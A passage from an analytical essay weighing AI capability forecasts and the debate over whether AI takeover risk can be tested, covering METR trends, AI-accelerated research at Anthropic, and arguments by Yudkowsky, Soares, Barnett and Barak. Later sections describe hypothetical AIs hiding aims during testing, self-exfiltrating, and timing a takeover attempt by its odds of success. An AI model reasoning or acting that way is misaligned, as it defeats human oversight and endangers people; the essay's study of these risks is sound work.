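The extrapolations so far assume that people do most of the research. If AI does more and more of it, capabilities could improve faster than METR's trend line implies.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, which is a reason for some caution. Even if AI leads a large share of the work, progress may not be much faster, since many of the tasks it takes over could be ones that weren't causing delays. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models yet enabled it to make two years of progress in one.

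METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company checking this and reached a more worrying conclusion. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement) that, by METR's best guess, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had seen test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three that were better than anything the public could use. Those scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. If AI was responsible for 80% of the extra speed, as METR guessed, Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without it.

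Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the acceleration AI caused. Rodriguez says that METR ruled out extra computing power as the source, and that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. However, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic had been behind its rivals, and that catching up is easier than leading.

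In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the argument that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. He thinks someone could argue this from Anthropic's public models alone, but not once its unreleased models are included. METR's researchers hadn't expected much acceleration before they began, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them toward finding it.

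Doubling the speed of AI progress is not enough for an explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress. For that, each improvement has to speed up research enough to offset the next one being harder to find. Naam estimated that this feedback loop was five to ten times too weak. Whether the loop is strong enough matters a lot for some forecasts and little for others, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months.

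| Each later doubling takes | Time for 2 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 7.6 months | 26 months |
| the same time | 8 months | 40 months |
| 10% more time than the one before | 8.4 months | 64 months |

Two doublings take the horizon from a working week to about a month of work, and the three cases reach that point within four weeks of each other. After ten doublings the horizon is about 20 years of work, and the fastest case gets there more than three years before the slowest. In the first case the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. That can't be literally true, but anyone with that forecast should expect something dramatic before then.

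Nobody has enough data to tell which row is right. The METR author who wrote about the limits of time horizons says that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a setting of this kind. Depending on its value, the model forecasts the first AI that can automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. METR's chart is therefore quite informative about what models will be able to do next year, but much less so about when superintelligence might arrive.

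### When a trend deserves more trust than a base rate

People had a very similar argument at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. In March 2020 Tyler Cowen divided them into "growthers" and "base-raters". Growthers expected a disaster because cases were multiplying quickly. New diseases had rarely upset normal life in rich countries, so base-raters expected this one to fade.

The growthers were right that month, and not just by luck. They knew the outbreak was growing because each infected person was infecting more than one other, and nothing in sight was going to stop it within a few weeks. The outbreaks in the reassuring base rate had mostly ended before they grew like this, so they weren't very similar cases.

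But a trend can predict better than a base rate in the short term and still be useless in the long term. Anyone who kept extrapolating the growth in cases would soon have been wrong. If an outbreak of 100,000 cases kept doubling every three days, the total would exceed the world's population in about seven weeks. Real epidemics slow down when people stay at home or become immune.

Something similar seems to be true of AI. METR's record covers about 16 doublings, from GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds, to models that can do a week's work. Two more doublings, to a month, would be a fairly small step. Anyone who predicts that this step won't happen because technologies usually disappoint should be able to say what will prevent it in the next year or so. It isn't enough to say that exponential growth always ends, because it can continue for decades first, as Moore's law did for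 half a century before it ended.

The case for extrapolating this trend is weaker than it was for the virus in one respect. Epidemiologists understood how infections spread, but nobody has a good theory of why more computing power and better training should double the time horizon every few months. The further someone extrapolates, the more weight they should give to the base rate from past technologies. Technologies that developed quickly in the laboratory, such as the electric motor, still took decades to change the economy, and METR's chart doesn't measure economic effects.

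### Ability and danger

Even a perfect forecast of capability would leave open how dangerous the systems will be. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, could cause catastrophic harm. That worry is reasonable, but they didn't measure the risk. It would also depend on what the system was trying to do, what its owners gave it access to, and how well other people had prepared.

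These other factors can increase or reduce the danger as models improve. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it focused on ability because it thought lack of ability was the main thing keeping current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. It expected the models' aims to matter more as they became more capable. So the danger could stay close to zero for years and then rise quickly. It could also grow more slowly than ability if defenders use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

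Different dangers also depend on different success rates. A criminal who can try again after every failure doesn't need a reliable model, so the task lengths METR reports at 50% and 80% success would understate what they could do. An AI that tried to seize power might need to succeed 99% of the time at every stage, if people were likely to notice its first failure. METR can't measure task lengths at that success rate. Its researchers estimate that doing so would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and in January 2026 they had 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

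## How earlier predictions on both sides have fared

People have been making confident predictions about AI for 70 years, and many of them can now be checked. Nobody kept a complete list, though. Each side remembers the other's worst mistakes, but no one can work out from those how often forecasters are wrong.

### Forecasts that came too early

Sceptics often start with the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. Its organisers proposed that ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in two months. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a sign of how close to AI researchers felt once they had programmable computers and thought only the software was missing. But the organisers predicted an advance, not a finished thinking machine, so the proposal is a weaker example of overoptimism than its reputation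 suggests.

Herbert Simon, who attended the workshop and later won the Nobel prize in economics, was much more clearly wrong. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That deadline passed in 1985, and machines still can't do all the work people can.

Geoffrey Hinton, now one of the best-known people warning about extinction from AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of scans. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

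These failed predictions are good reasons to distrust a researcher who says that human-level AI is nearly here, but they are poor evidence of how often such researchers are wrong, since people repeat them because they failed. The annual State of AI Report offers a fairer sample because it publishes about ten predictions a year and grades every one. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Fewer than half came fully true, even though the report graded its own forecasts and most of them looked only a year ahead.

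Bolder forecasts haven't necessarily done worse. *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades a 2024 essay of the same name that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as still open, two as too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade away, as clearly wrong.

### Limits that fell sooner than expected

The opposite mistake is to treat something AI can't do now as a lasting limit. Some tests that researchers designed to be hard for AI stayed hard for only months.

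ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles where the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs both. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI.

| Test | Best AI score around launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
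| ARC-AGI-2 | Single digits, March 2025 | Over 50%, December 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% of 50 problems, July 2025 | 97.6% of 43 problems, September 2026 |

On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it, each with a different harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. It scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies' models, and 99.9% on a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. The difference between the scores reflects the change of harness rather than progress over time, so only the 62.7% can be compared with the 0.5% from March.

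The FrontierMath scores also call for caution, because Epoch found errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026. Those errors may have caused some of the early failures. But even if 42% of the original 50 Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best early model's two or three correct answers would have been only about 9% of the other 29. The corrections therefore can't explain most of the rise to 97.6%.

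These tests are also a biased sample, since they get attention for how quickly AI beat them. SimpleBench, the set of trick questions that language models still haven't mastered, gets less. Narayanan and Kapoor compare beating a benchmark to reaching a false summit, where climbers find the real peak is further on. They point out that researchers aimed for decades at the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. Language models can arguably pass it now, but they don't have all the abilities people expected to come with it.

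Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In a 2026 report on its panel of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Respondents to a 2025 survey on AI progress, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. But they predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

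Researchers worried about AI have also sometimes underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, published an influential forecast in 2020 that depended on how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for a given result. She assumed that efficiency would improve by 30% a year, but Scott Alexander later put the rate at 200%, according to a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, efficiency would improve less than fourfold at the rate she assumed and 243-fold at the rate he gave.

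### How AI 2027 has done so far

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made unusually specific predictions, so their scenario is easier to grade than most. They said 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that alone won't refute them.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The biggest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than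 the $18 billion they predicted.

The 65% figure depends on how they combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. On time horizons, progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of their model but 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

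Forecasters who grade their own work can also be unintentionally generous. One reader asked how the authors could grade a prediction about the size of the leading company's lead without saying which company was leading. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by another reader, independently found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September. Naam is much less impressed, because of his data on real tasks inside OpenAI.

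Slower progress than predicted may not be very reassuring. AI 2027 has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasters calculated that progress at 65% of the predicted pace would move this to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They thought slower growth in computing power would delay it by about another year.

The scenario's grades then improved. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right about Anthropic, AI was already speeding up its own development by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

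The original scenario got this right, and the same forecasters' later model got it wrong. That judgment depends on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't fully check. The forecasters have been open about changing their minds, but their forecasts have moved so much in three months that the latest date is only a rough estimate.

### Can AI beat people at forecasting?

Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. In April 2025, they said that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams that might use simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

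The evidence at the time supported them. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results of four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and AI systems, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals won all four, with their largest lead in the last. In February 2026, Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

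AI caught up sooner than that on at least one measure. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had about matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how people would have done on the newer questions. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

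People and AI systems competed on the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, which an AI won for the first time in September. AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

None of this quite meets the terms of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because matching superforecasters isn't outperforming them and neither competition was only about geopolitics. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench generates some of its questions from sources such as Yahoo! Finance, and the Cup asked, for example, whether American states would restrict data centres. The Cup also wasn't a contest against organised teams of professionals. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, calls such tournament wins "more like exhibition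 results".

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) proposes combining superforecasters with AI. Such a team might well beat AI alone, but an AI agent that does most of the research is hardly a simple automated tool. If people may use the best AI available, the prediction becomes almost impossible to get wrong, since a team could always copy the AI's answer.

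The prediction therefore still stands, though it looks much less safe than it did in April 2025. It rests on the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The next couple of years should be a better test of that idea, which would be wrong if AI pulled clearly ahead of trained people instead of staying roughly level with them.

These contests also don't cover every kind of forecasting question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But a government choosing a policy needs to know what would happen if it adopted the policy. AI had done significantly worse on questions of that kind about a year earlier, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters.

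### Can AI beat people at persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The strongest evidence against it comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had picked the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

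The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

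A later experiment measured actions as well as opinions. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p.

These results show that AI can be more persuasive than trained people, but Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim didn't rule that out. Changing an opinion in a survey has no consequences for the participant. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, and people often choose to give to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test that used a £20 donation, saying it didn't show whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous, so they didn't change their terms after seeing these results.

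The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the donors got a new chance to give about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the fundraisers' earlier conversations made a detectable difference. Fading matters less for fraud, which might take only one conversation, than for winning a vote next year, which would take repeated ones.

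The most awkward finding for Narayanan and Kapoor is probably that AI seems to have won these experiments mostly because of its speed, which they had dismissed as irrelevant to most real tasks. Speed matters in forecasting too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. Narayanan and Kapoor did say it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limits such as impatience, but people using AI outside an experiment don't have to make it write slowly.

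### Have the warnings been false alarms?

Some sceptics argue that earlier warnings about dangerous AI were not followed by disaster, so current warnings can be ignored. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that is very weak by today's standards, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

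Alexander replied to this kind of argument in his 2024 post "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument". His main example is a patient who wants to try an experimental drug (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, and it turns out to be fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had warned only that one of the doses might kill the patient, without predicting that any particular dose would.

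When no disaster follows a warning, how much that counts against the warning depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose someone gave each of four generations of AI a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If that forecast were right, there would be about an 81% chance that none of them caused one, so four safe generations would be only weak evidence against it. If the person had given each generation a 90% chance, the probability of four safe results would be one in 10,000, and people would be right to stop trusting that person's warnings.

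The example proves less than it seems to, because readers already know that almost any drug is deadly at a high enough dose, while people disagree about whether AI becomes deadly at some level of ability. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked when a doctor should conclude that a drug is harmless.

Another commenter answered with a calculation. Suppose someone is 99% sure that an event will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. After 500 days without it, they should still be 98% sure that it will happen, and after 990 days, only about 50% sure. Repeated false alarms should lower confidence, but mostly when few opportunities remain.

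It is hard to tell how many chances AI has had to cause a catastrophe. People have been building it since the 1950s without one, but no system has yet come close to the level that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore weaker evidence against their view than it would be against someone who had predicted that GPT-4 would take over the world.

Another objection is that AI may not be much like the drug, because safe experience with weaker systems can make stronger ones less dangerous. One commenter thought that people who had plenty of practice stopping misuse of today's systems, and many such systems on their side, could probably stop one ten times larger. This is reasonable if abilities grow gradually and defenders learn from each generation, but less reassuring if one company's systems improve very quickly in secret.

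Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. If nothing happens by May 2027, sceptics will probably add his prediction to their list of false alarms. Whether they should depends on what probability he meant by "reasonable". If he meant 10%, there was a 90% chance that nothing would happen even if his estimate was right.

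The doctor's example doesn't justify obeying every warning either. A doctor who would object to any dose tells the patient nothing about whether the next one is dangerous. The patient has to ask why the doctor is worried, and whether that reason applies more strongly at 1,000 mg than at 500 mg.

### From capability to catastrophe

Almost all of these resolved predictions are about what AI can do, how quickly it improves or how much money it earns. They are useful for estimating when a very capable system might arrive, but much less useful for estimating what would happen afterwards.

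Suppose two people each give a 20% chance to superintelligence within ten years. One thinks it would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 0.1%, so their overall estimates of catastrophe are 2% and 0.02%. If both people double the chance they give to superintelligence because AI systems have beaten several benchmarks, their overall estimates rise to 4% and 0.04%, which are still a hundredfold apart.

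Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't settled whom to trust about the long term either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on particular dangers, to predict threats to humanity. The experts gave much higher odds of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 of their shorter-term predictions and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

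The grading of *AI 2027* has the same gap. Its authors could check revenue and test scores against published figures, but not the scenario's most important claim, that AI systems will come to have aims their developers didn't intend and will hide them. They did look for public signs of misbehaviour, and listed Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample to their prediction that such extreme incidents would stop. But as one commenter pointed out, nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned as they would a test score, at least until something goes wrong.

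## Why predictions about smarter-than-human systems are hard to check

A claim about what a superintelligence would want has no set date when it can be checked against results, as a revenue forecast does. People who are concerned about catastrophic outcomes and people who aren't each complain that the other side's view can't be tested, and both complaints have some merit.

### Where the difficulty comes from

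No superintelligence exists for anyone to observe, but a good theory can help make up for missing observations. In 1945 nobody had seen a uranium bomb explode, but the physicists who designed the first one were confident enough to do without a full test. They had measured how neutrons behave in uranium and could use theory to predict what a larger amount would do. AI researchers can measure how abilities grow with computing power, but they have no comparable theory for predicting which aims a trained network will end up with.

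A superintelligence would also be smarter than the people making predictions about it. Someone who plays against the chess program Stockfish can be almost sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. If they could predict its moves, they could play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of a conflict with a superintelligence, which could use strategies that no human can currently anticipate. They do describe one scenario, in which a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out several places where ordinary precautions, such as better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, might have stopped it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a superintelligence would find another strategy if one were blocked, as Stockfish would against a beginner.

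But people trust Stockfish to win because they have watched it win. Chess ratings turn past results into forecasts, and a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score 91%, and one rated 800 points above is expected to score 99%. These ratings are calculated from past results, and there are none between humanity and a superintelligence. The two sides also wouldn't start with equal resources, and even the chess engine Stockfish loses to a grandmaster who starts with a large enough advantage in pieces. The chess comparison is a good reason not to demand a detailed account of how people would lose, but it doesn't justify being sure that they would.

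A system that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so good test results may not show how it will behave elsewhere.

Finally, the most important failure might leave nobody alive to learn from it, so if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the evidence confirming their prediction would come too late to be useful.

### Before and after

In their main argument about testing, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into the time before a system could kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and the time after. They argue that researchers can experiment safely only in the first period. The methods developed then must work on the first try in the second, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed.

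The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted at length in a comment on Boaz Barak's *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025), describes a test for a colleague called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching, and that they can beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his good conduct there reveals little about what he would do once he could order the army to intimidate parliament.

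Researchers could try to make the test more realistic by reading an AI's internal workings to predict what it would do with a real opportunity, or by fooling it into believing that it has one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the system thinks, and that nobody can check that theory under the conditions of a real opportunity. The system's thinking may also change greatly as it becomes more capable, and it may build successors that work differently inside.

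They accept that engineers occasionally get something right on the first try. Some space probes work, for example, even though nobody can fully reproduce their operating conditions on Earth. They think those engineers succeed because they understand their machines very well, and that AI developers lack this understanding of their systems.

This is a good argument that tests before the gap can't settle what happens after it, but it doesn't show that the methods will fail. As one of Barak's commenters says, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A new environment is dangerous only if it differs in some way that matters, so Yudkowsky and Soares also need their claim that training rarely produces the aims developers intended. If that claim is doubtful, the gap is a reason to be uncertain about the outcome but not a reason to expect extinction.

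### The charge that nothing could refute them

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evidence can't count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about existing AI systems, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence, and they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory only explains each new observation afterwards.

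Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendliness is weak evidence about a system's aims when a company has repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. They say that many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely for now, and that most of those goals would turn out badly if the AI pursued them as hard as it could.

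Barnett and his co-authors compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The colleague could be generous, or could be planning to poison everyone. Someone could even claim that most of the possible goals behind sharing cookies aren't generous. But nobody sensible would believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

The number of goals a smarter-than-human system could have doesn't show whether it would be dangerous. Judging the danger by that number is like deciding that an alien starship is safer because we can invent more harmless stories about it. Possible goals aren't all equally likely, and training presumably makes some far more likely than others.

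The comparison is weaker as a reason to trust AI. People know a lot about their colleagues, including that almost none of them are poisoners, and this colleague could have poisoned the office last week but didn't. Present AI systems have never had an equivalent opportunity, so their restraint is not evidence about their character. S.K., who answered the essay paragraph by paragraph on the forum LessWrong, points out that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity today would gain nothing by it.

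Since no one can test the theory directly, both sides argue from analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced a species that loves ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains none of what an organism learns during its lifetime. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every number in the network a little at a time. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who will very probably come to consider lending at interest immoral if everyone around them does.

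A reader of a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that developers only choose a fairly simple measure of success, often by guesswork, and a fixed rule then sets those numbers. Both points seem correct. Adjusting every number gives developers close control over behaviour in the situations that training covers. Neither evolution nor upbringing is much of a guide to behaviour in situations that training doesn't cover, such as holding power over humanity.

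### Does gradual progress remove the gap?

Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sharp line between the time before AI systems can resist human control and the time after. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle ground, where a system can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and where people can notice problems and correct them. They think OpenAI made its models much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and patching it, rather than by discovering a solution to alignment.

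Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes the same argument in more detail. He imagines many Bobs, each more capable than the last, all doing real work. One would start as an intern, and later ones would manage teams, run a town and then a province. Disaster could come without warning only if every one of them hid its intentions perfectly, and AI systems so far aren't perfect at anything. Barak thinks humanity could still fail, but he expects it would have had "many shots and missed them all", with harms that grew over time while people did too little about them.

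Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the idea of having only one try at making smarter-than-human AI safe makes sense only if AI leaps suddenly from below human level to far above it. She notes that Yudkowsky disagrees, and he seems to be right on this point. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first time that some system could win a conflict with humanity if it tried, and nobody will have tested a system in that position before. The speed of improvement affects how different that system is from the ones people have tested. If each step is small and takes years, the last safe test will closely resemble the real situation, but it may not if AI research speeds up so much that the steps take weeks.

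Smooth growth in power can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. One of Barak's commenters imagines an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once it believes the chance has reached 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and attempts a takeover on day 23. If a careful company tricked it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would try on day 18, when its real chance was 18%, and the company would probably survive and learn a great deal. But the company would have to fool a very capable system without knowing the threshold.

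Barak replies that there will be many copies of each model, from several companies, and that some might get caught even if all of them calculated their chances correctly. He also doubts that an AI already in control of a decent-sized company would keep acting as a loyal servant so that some later model could take over. It would presumably use the power it had. This is plausible, and it is a problem for any scenario in which all AI systems wait for the same day.

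Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", told Barak that he also expects progress to be fairly continuous, but fast. He doubts that people will see an AI try to seize its company's data centre, get caught and be shut down before another one succeeds. If he expected several such failed attempts, he would agree that people might learn to control systems at that level.

Another problem with learning from failures is that people can study only the deceptive systems they catch. Suppose that AI systems above some level of ability can reliably hide bad intentions, and that takeover becomes possible only at a higher level. Everything researchers knew about deception would then come from systems that were bad at it. Between the two levels, they would see nothing wrong, whether or not their methods had worked. The patches that improved GPT-5's predecessors don't help much with this, since developers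 had to see those faults to fix them.

Even if developers succeeded after the gap, they would have to succeed again with each more powerful generation. If each generation had an independent 5% chance of going fatally wrong, the chance that at least one of ten did so would be about 40%. Experience with earlier generations could make later ones safer and lower that 5%, but earlier successes wouldn't make a fatal failure reversible.

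### How much should good behaviour count?

The cookies and Bob are both stories about how to interpret good behaviour, and a little arithmetic makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that today's alignment methods will last as AI becomes more powerful and that they will fail. They then see that current models behave well. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that alignment will last:

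P(lasts | good) = P(good | lasts) / [P(good | lasts) + P(good | fails)]

This short form works only because the starting odds are even. If alignment will last, good behaviour today is very likely, say 95%. The result then depends on how likely the same behaviour would be if alignment were going to fail.

| Chance of good behaviour now if alignment will fail | Chance that alignment lasts, after good behaviour | Chance that alignment lasts, after bad behaviour |
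|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% |

In the second row, a person who expected weak systems to behave well in either case learns very little when they do. In the third row, a person who thought doomed methods would probably already be going wrong has good reason to be relieved when weak systems behave well. Barnett and colleagues reason as if they were in the third row, while Yudkowsky and Soares are somewhere near the first two.

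Collier thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence", because they list cases of AI misbehaviour that support it but dismiss evidence of good behaviour. The rows also show that some of this imbalance is legitimate. In the second row, good behaviour raises the estimate by four points and bad behaviour lowers it by 30, because bad behaviour is more surprising. But good behaviour still has to count as some evidence. Someone who says it is no evidence at all is in the first row, where bad behaviour is no evidence either, so they can't use the list of misbehaviour to support the thesis.

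How much we learn from repeated good behavior in weak systems depends on whether each generation is an independent test. Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that alignment will last, and each generation independently has a 95% chance of behaving well if it will last and an 80% chance if it will fail. Ten well-behaved generations would then raise the estimate to 85%. But if the 80% instead means that four in five fatal flaws never appear in weak systems, no number of well-behaved weak systems can raise the estimate above 56%.

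Once people know how the models behave, they can choose whichever number suits them, so what each side predicted beforehand matters a great deal. The record is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly. This is a milder failure than predicting the opposite, but it suggests that their theory fits the present less naturally than they now say. Collier adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. Yudkowsky had also reached his conclusion about alien values by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would build AI by hand. He has kept the conclusion even though that main premise has been replaced. It might rest on something deeper, but he might also have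 been going to keep it anyway.

AI Futures Project, Yudkowsky and Soares, and others treat a system that games its reward as an important warning. But they don't earn much credit for predicting this misbehaviour, because researchers had seen it long before anyone worried about language models. A commenter on the repost of the essay cites a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

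### What would change each side's mind?

A commenter who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's fears gave Barak two answers to this question. One was near-zero failure on alignment tests that are well within a model's abilities, with no improper refusals, no lies in its written reasoning and no deleted code. The other was a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. Somebody could observe either result, but the commenter admitted that even these would probably not change the overall verdict. Another commenter warned that researchers who aim for zero measured failures may only teach models to hide their failures.

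It is also fair to ask sceptics what evidence would prove them wrong, and they don't do much better. Two theories can be tested against each other only where their predictions differ. Yudkowsky made predictions that could have failed and that differed from those of people who thought AI would remain a passive tool. He makes hardly any that differ from those of an optimist who also expects powerful, independent AI systems but thinks they will stay friendly. Before such a system has the chance to take over, both he and the optimist expect it to seem helpful, so if that makes Yudkowsky's view unfalsifiable, the optimist's view is unfalsifiable too.

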